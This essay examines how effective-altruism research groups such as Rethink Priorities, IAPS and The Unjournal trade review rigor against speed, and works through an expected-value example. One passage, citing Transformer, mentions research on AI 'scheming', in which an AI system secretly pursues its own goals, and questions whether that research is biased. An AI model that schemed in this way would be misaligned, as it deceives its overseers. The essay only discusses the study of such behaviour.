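An organization could hire specialists directly instead of going through a journal. Bouchard (2026) proposed this in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, posted on the EA Forum on 26 May 2026. Bouchard wanted experts to read research proposals as well as drafts, because criticism of a finished paper can come too late to save the project. The post's example was research by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, on how long a task AI systems can complete. Bouchard thought this research contained avoidable errors. The cultured-meat forecast is better evidence for reviewing proposals, because a faulty question spoiled some of its data.

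The post itself contained an error, which a reader caught by checking the source. Bouchard had recommended a review service, believing that the academic publisher Wiley ran it. Clara Torres Latorre, a research mathematician, at first accepted this and objected only to the service's promise of reviews in ten days. About 13 hours later, Torres Latorre opened the link, found no sign of Wiley and warned that the company looked disreputable. Bouchard apologized and corrected the post about 25 hours after it went up.

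Torres Latorre supported sending more research to journals but doubted that paying reviewers would make them fast. Mathematics journals usually allow 60 to 90 days for a review, and the whole process takes at least six months. Torres Latorre had spent 10 to 15 hours reviewing a recent paper, and considered $300 to $500 reasonable for that work and Bouchard's suggested $150 to $250 meager. Even then, Torres Latorre would probably decline, because a ten-day deadline might leave only one weekend free. Academics mostly review as part of their salaried work and expect others to review their papers in return.

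At The Unjournal's rate of about $50 an hour, two outside reviews of 10 to 15 hours each would cost $1,000 to $1,500, or roughly 1% to 2% of Wildeford's price for an in-depth Rethink Priorities project. Finding suitable reviewers and waiting for them is harder than paying them. In the later discussion of *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, one commenter said that several organizations had tried conventional peer review and been disappointed for those reasons.

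Paying for reviews also doesn't guarantee that an organization will act on them. Thorstad commented under Bouchard's post that Open Philanthropy had commissioned academic reviews of some of its better-known reports, that some of the reviews were unenthusiastic, and that it had not always acted on them.

AI may eventually take over some of the checking. One commenter expected Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, to outperform the paid services. *Grant Proposal* describes The Unjournal's plan to measure how often language models detect misleading claims that its human evaluators have identified, and how often the models raise false objections.

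### Should reviewers' comments be public?

Readers can judge a review better if they can see it. That was the issue in a 2022 dispute over a climate report of more than 400 pages, which John Halstead wrote as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead concluded that climate change was very unlikely to cause human extinction. Critics on the EA Forum complained that the report neglected research on how one disaster can set off another, and asked who had reviewed it.

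Halstead named 19 reviewers, many of them professors or other specialists in climate science, agriculture or conflict. Most Forum research receives less outside expertise. One critic replied that commenting on sections of an online document is quite different from anonymous review of the whole. Another asked whether anyone had examined the overall method, and Halstead answered that many people had looked at the full report and were free to point out omissions.

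One of the critics then asked Halstead to publish all the comments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Halstead agreed to ask the reviewers for permission but was wary of burdening people who had already given a lot of time. A couple of them had not replied to an earlier request, and Halstead thought it would be odd to publish comments on only some sections. Halstead reported accepting the vast majority of the suggested changes, but readers could not check this without seeing the comments.

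There are reasons to keep reviews private. Aczel and colleagues noted that reviewers who sign their names may go easier on powerful researchers for fear of retaliation, and that some may refuse to review at all. But signing can also encourage more careful and courteous reports and expose conflicts of interest. A journal can also publish reviews without naming the reviewers, which would have answered much of the demand for Halstead's comments, although specialists in a small field can sometimes guess who wrote a review.

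Public criticism, meanwhile, had mixed results. About 60 comments into the discussion, one participant complained that almost nobody had engaged with the technical content, probably because the report was so long. Later, a reader checked a permafrost paper that Halstead had cited and noticed that the figure of about 1 trillion tonnes of carbon covered only the top three meters of soil, while the paper's total was at least 1.7 trillion.

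### Animal Charity Evaluators' plan

Around 2017, Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, announced a formal plan to replace its case-by-case decisions about review. It had previously sought comments from board members, volunteer statisticians, the charities under discussion and whole Facebook groups. But some projects received more scrutiny than others, and staff were often unsure when a piece was ready or who should decide.

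Under the plan, each project would have a "primary critic", a staff member who would look for flaws throughout the work and make sure the authors dealt with them. A research editor would read an early version for structure and content and a later one for wording. Everyone else on the research team would review the project at least once. Larger projects would also go to outside reviewers, who would get specific questions but could comment on anything. Smaller projects would go to outside reviewers if time allowed.

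Animal Charity Evaluators committed to seeking external review for larger projects, while the global health team at Rethink Priorities only hoped for it when describing its process. Animal Charity Evaluators was still testing its plan and did not publish the full details, so outsiders can't tell whether the plan caught more errors. The primary critic, as a staff member, would be no more independent than a manager, but would decide when a project needed outside help and from whom. On the cultured-meat forecast, that person might have sent the questions to a cell biologist before the forecasters began.

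## When delay costs more than error

In July 2023, a month after its founders had defended slower work, Rethink Priorities published a review of its first five years that covered mistakes as well as achievements. The organization admitted that in several cases staff had worked on a project for too long and "would've had more impact by releasing the work earlier". They had found it hard to tell when further research stopped being worthwhile. The organization did not name the projects or estimate how much the delays had reduced their impact.

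The same review lists another mistake that may help explain the delays. In its early years, Rethink Priorities often had no clear plan for how a project would influence decisions. Researchers who don't know which decision a report is for have no deadline, so they can always find a reason to keep working on it.

The review also called for more professional research standards. This is compatible with faster work, because most of a long project goes to research and little to checking. In the global health team's five-week schedule, managers usually reviewed a draft about two days before it was due. A team could drop a week of reading, add two days of review and still finish sooner.

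### The AI governance team speeds up

The AI governance team was already moving to faster work. In June 2023, the month of the founders' explanation, its co-lead wrote on the EA Forum that the team's 11 staff would now focus on short, rapid projects. Governments and the public had become more concerned about AI than the team had expected, major new laws looked more likely, and many "windows of opportunity" had opened. Research on broad strategy was also going out of date sooner because the field was changing so quickly.

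The team planned to shorten most projects, split large ones into several smaller ones and usually give each person one major task at a time. Staff working on AI companies' safety practices expected to publish new recommendations every two to four weeks from mid-August. The co-lead thought shorter projects were useful for reasons besides the pace of events, but described most of the changes as small or moderate and said the team might later reverse some of them. The co-lead warned at the start of the post that it left out most of the reasoning, because the co-lead had no time for more and thought a rough update was better than none.

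The team's work later moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Rethink Priorities launched. Peter Wildeford is the institute's chief strategy officer. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* promised both deep research and quick briefings for decision-makers with immediate needs. The institute began under Rethink Priorities' legal and financial umbrella, and Davis expected it to become a fully separate organization in 2026.

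IAPS has continued to do both slow and fast work. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) counted eight major reports and described a rapid analysis of the White House's AI Action Plan and an expert panel held the day after the plan came out. Even a careful submission can't shape a plan that officials have already finished. IAPS had sent the government comments while officials were still developing the plan, and it later said that some provisions reflected its recommendations (IAPS, 2025).

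Other work has a short useful life even without a formal deadline. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* is a memo on what the executive branch should focus on over the next six months to prepare for sudden jumps in AI capabilities. Five weeks of review would use up about a fifth of that period.

### Who checks the quick work

The institute has described its review process in job advertisements. IAPS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) sought someone to run a team of three to six researchers working on AI chips. Reviewing the team's output directly would be a core duty, and the manager would be responsible for the quality of both long reports and rapid work. Other senior staff and "a strong network of external experts" could help with reviewing. Another IAPS advertisement with the same title, for a team working on the security of advanced AI, used almost the same words, so the arrangement probably wasn't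 limited to one team.

IAPS's review process is close to the global health team's, in which a manager reads everything. IAPS told applicants that it did not expect them to be experts in every area, which makes outside help more important. But its job advertisements don't say when a report must go to an outside expert, or whether an analysis written overnight gets the same scrutiny as a major report. IAPS says on its governance page that it refuses money from for-profit companies, which protects it from one source of bias but not from mistakes such as misreading an export rule.

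In September 2026, IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* asked for people who could write "quickly, clearly, and with high reasoning transparency". Reasoning transparency means stating how each source supports a conclusion, how confident the author is and what remains uncertain. It is a fast, partial substitute for review because readers can discount a claim the author admits is shaky. It doesn't help with mistakes the author hasn't noticed.

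Rethink Priorities also planned a new AI Strategy team for 2026. Davis wanted it to produce rapid analyses and short memos, and to test its assumptions with researchers, policy advisers and philanthropists. Davis sought $270,000 to employ two researchers for a year, or $525,000 for four. kierangreig (2025), in *kierangreig's Quick takes*, invited expressions of interest from analysts in November and announced the search for a team lead two months later. Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead* asked applicants to "balance analytical rigor with speed" and to establish the team's quality control system. The organization was therefore raising money for quick research before anyone had settled how the team would check it.

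### Posting first and correcting in public

A researcher in a hurry can also publish a rough version and let readers find the problems. The researcher then gets feedback while it is still easy to change direction. Readers may know things that no manager knows, and their objections stay beside the text where others can see them.

Many AI safety researchers do this on LessWrong, a public discussion site. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits the site with fast, detailed, good-faith discussions that academic venues rarely offer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

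A reader's question recently led Rethink Priorities to correct a published estimate. In May, after several years of research, the organization launched the Cross-Cause Fund to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities 2026). *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reported that the fund had distributed more than $700,000, and described its model as a work in progress. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how the researchers had estimated that a dollar given to a campaign against cages helps 3.6 to 22 hens. About five days later, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities replied that the upper figure should have been 29 and that she had fixed the typo.

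Grilo had also pointed out that the estimate drew on the campaign's average past results, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar will achieve. Duffy agreed that this problem mattered more. The team had cut the figures from one of its two sources by 70% to allow for it, which she called a rough guess, and hoped to find better evidence for a later version. Public comment got the typo fixed within a week, but the larger weakness remained after the first $700,000 had been paid out.

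David Manheim, who later evaluated the cultured-meat forecast, writes for both journals and forums and is more doubtful about quick posts. In a LessWrong discussion, Manheim argued that authors who avoid peer review can easily mistake weak work for "actual progress". Referees would quickly show that some of it hasn't been thought through or repeats research the authors have never heard of. Friendly comments from readers with the same gaps in their knowledge could make the problem worse. An outsider in the discussion gave the example of people applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried it before.

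Manheim favored posting a preprint, a paper released before peer review, over waiting for a journal to accept the work. Manheim noted that authors could also submit the preprint to a journal, read the referees' comments and then decide whether to finish the process. They would get speed and expert criticism, though referees might resent reviewing papers for authors who never meant to publish in the journal.

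### Fast feedback from a small community

The value of quick feedback also depends on who gives it. According to Transformer, AI safety researchers have built their own system of training, funding and publication, largely outside universities. Many of them know one another socially and depend on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving alone has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.

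These ties save time. An independent researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. But people who share friends, funders and assumptions may also share blind spots. Transformer cited a paper that raised this concern about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. It noted that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers reporting such behavior, and that people who already fear rogue AI may be too quick to see scheming in their results.

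Slower review isn't necessarily better. Academics in computer science increasingly hand their reviewing to ChatGPT because the work is hard and unpaid. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who scrutinized papers before release. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Such review delays publication without making the research more accurate.

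Outside experts might offer independent review, but they would have to be quick. In April 2026, The Unjournal invited specialists to discuss how its evaluations of AI research could be "timely enough to matter" (*AI Safety & Governance Evaluation*, 2026). It had been tracking AI as a priority for more than a year without committing to a clear strategy.

One of its examples was an October 2025 post by Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards an AI model for successful attempts. Ord concluded that this stage used computing power far less efficiently than earlier training did, and that it might be near an effective limit. His calculation relied on slopes he had estimated by eye from charts with no numbers on their axes. The EA Forum drew more attention to the argument with a themed series in February 2026, but by April nobody had independently reconstructed the calculation.

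By then, new experiments had reported ways to get past apparent plateaus, Manheim had published a critique, and Ord was presenting the prediction as one about 2027 and later. The Unjournal asked whether an evaluation was still worth doing. If so, it could check only Ord's arithmetic or review all the newer evidence, and publish either a full evaluation or a quick post. It also asked whether AI tools that pick out a paper's main claims could support a faster, lighter kind of review. Eight people responded. The Unjournal's evaluation of the cultured-meat forecast was still useful three years after publication, but six months may have been too long to wait for an evaluation of Ord's post.

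### Do quicker reports contain more errors?

Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, researches ideas for new charities and recruits people to start them. It limits how long its researchers can spend on each idea. When critics on the EA Forum questioned the quality of its reports, its director of research agreed that they were quicker, "scrappier" and less deep than other organizations' work. But the director doubted that they had more errors or worse reasoning than reports from groups such as GiveWell and Rethink Priorities.

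The evidence came from the organization's training program. In each cohort, about ten prospective founders spend a few weeks studying four or five reports. The director estimated that they found an average of 0.8 errors large enough to change a cost-effectiveness estimate by about 20%, and no major ones. This seemed to be in the same range as the number outsiders had found in GiveWell's work.

The test is reasonable in some ways, because someone about to spend years running a charity has a strong motive to check the case for it. But the director was estimating, and did not make clear whether the 0.8 was per report or per cohort, which could change the error rate four- or fivefold. The founders may also lack the expertise to spot a subtle mistake. A short report makes fewer claims, so it can contain as many errors as a long one and still be less reliable line by line. Leaving out an important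 study might also not count as an error.

The director called this evidence weak and suggested that an outside evaluator could compare the organizations. Charity Entrepreneurship's reports on ideas it rejects also get less scrutiny, because nobody uses them. One charity it helped to start closed, partly because of an error in the original research. Founders eventually discover whether an idea works, but checking a report this way is expensive.

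A case from 2021 shows more directly what can go wrong in a rush. An animal advocacy group asked Charity Entrepreneurship for help with a policy note, and the staff drafted it within 24 hours, bypassing their normal review. One staff member, who hadn't realized that the note would become part of a public report, copied text from another organization's private document. When the plagiarism came to light, Charity Entrepreneurship apologized the same day and spent three weeks assessing the risk of other cases. It found no more plagiarism in that staff member's past reports.

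The incident shows that a rough draft can spread further than its author expects. That is a problem for anyone who plans to publish first and correct later, because people who read or copy the first version may never see the corrected one. One incident isn't enough to conclude that quick work is usually worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is about to make a decision, and a report that arrives in time is worth $500,000. A serious error in it would cost $1 million. All numbers in this example are invented. Without further review, the chance of a serious error is 15%. Five weeks of review would cut it to 8%, but officials might decide before the review ends, and a late report is worth nothing.

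Publishing now is worth $500,000 minus 15% of $1 million, or $350,000 on average. A reviewed report that arrives in time is worth $500,000 minus 8% of $1 million, or $420,000. If *h* is the chance each week that the decision closes, the chance that it stays open for all five weeks is (1 − *h*)⁵, so reviewing first is worth (1 − *h*)⁵ × $420,000.

Review is worth more than immediate publication when the weekly chance is below about 3.6%, and less when it is above that. Review is worth about $380,000 at a weekly chance of 2% and about $325,000 at 5%.

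The researchers could also publish a draft now, label it unreviewed and release a corrected version after five weeks. Officials would use the draft, worth $350,000, if they decide before then, and the corrected version, worth $420,000, if they decide later.

| Weekly chance that the decision closes | Publish now, never revise | Review first | Publish a labeled draft, then revise |
|---|---|---|---|
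| 2% | $350,000 | $380,000 | $413,000 |
| 5% | $350,000 | $325,000 | $404,000 |
| 10% | $350,000 | $248,000 | $391,000 |

The labeled draft is the better choice in every case, but only because the example assumes that officials who are still deliberating will see the correction. At a weekly chance of 2%, reviewing first becomes better if they would see it less than about 47% of the time. The example also leaves out the harm the draft could do by misleading people outside the government. A label helps only if people keep it when they forward a paragraph or quote a number.

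The size of a possible mistake matters as much as the deadline. If a serious error would cost $2 million instead of $1 million, review is worth the wait as long as the chance of the window closing in any given week is below about 10%.

### AI policy and cause comparisons

In much AI policy work, speed matters more than extra rigor. An incident, a new model or an executive order can create demand for advice that lasts only days or weeks, and nobody knows in advance when that demand will end. A fixed deadline is easier to handle, because researchers can count back from it and book a reviewer. But mistakes can also do great harm, especially if they end up in a law that is hard to repeal. A quick summary of an executive order is therefore easier to justify than a quick recommendation for a new licensing system.

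Comparisons between causes usually allow more time. The Cross-Cause Fund distributes money in rounds, and Rethink Priorities can change the split from one round to the next. Waiting still has a downside, because donors meanwhile rely on worse guidance. This research can also be time-sensitive. Davis expected many major new donors to begin exploring effective giving in 2026 and planned research for early that year to guide them.

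Errors in this field may also last longer, because few other groups can contradict them. Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2025 only 2% of the effective altruism movement's prioritization effort went to comparing specific opportunities across causes. Nick Laing, a frequent commenter on the Forum, compared Rethink Priorities' position to Aristotle's dominance of philosophy. He worried that the researchers leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that this could affect the many judgments in the model. Davis replied that Laing had misidentified the main contributors, that several people had reviewed the work, and that the team had consulted its global health colleagues, the funds and outside specialists. Davis asked critics to identify specific choices they thought were wrong.

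That is a fair request, but it leaves much of the checking to volunteers. The model combines 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights and attitude to risk, using nine methods. Laing struggled to follow some of the underlying philosophy and so looked at the process instead.

Clara Torres Latorre, the mathematician who had questioned fast paid reviews, asked whether the results depended heavily on giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away. Duffy confirmed that they could, although combining many worldviews reduced this dependence, and said the team was preparing a more detailed analysis of the model's sensitivity. The fund was already accepting donations. No decision deadline was near, so the team could have finished that analysis before the launch.
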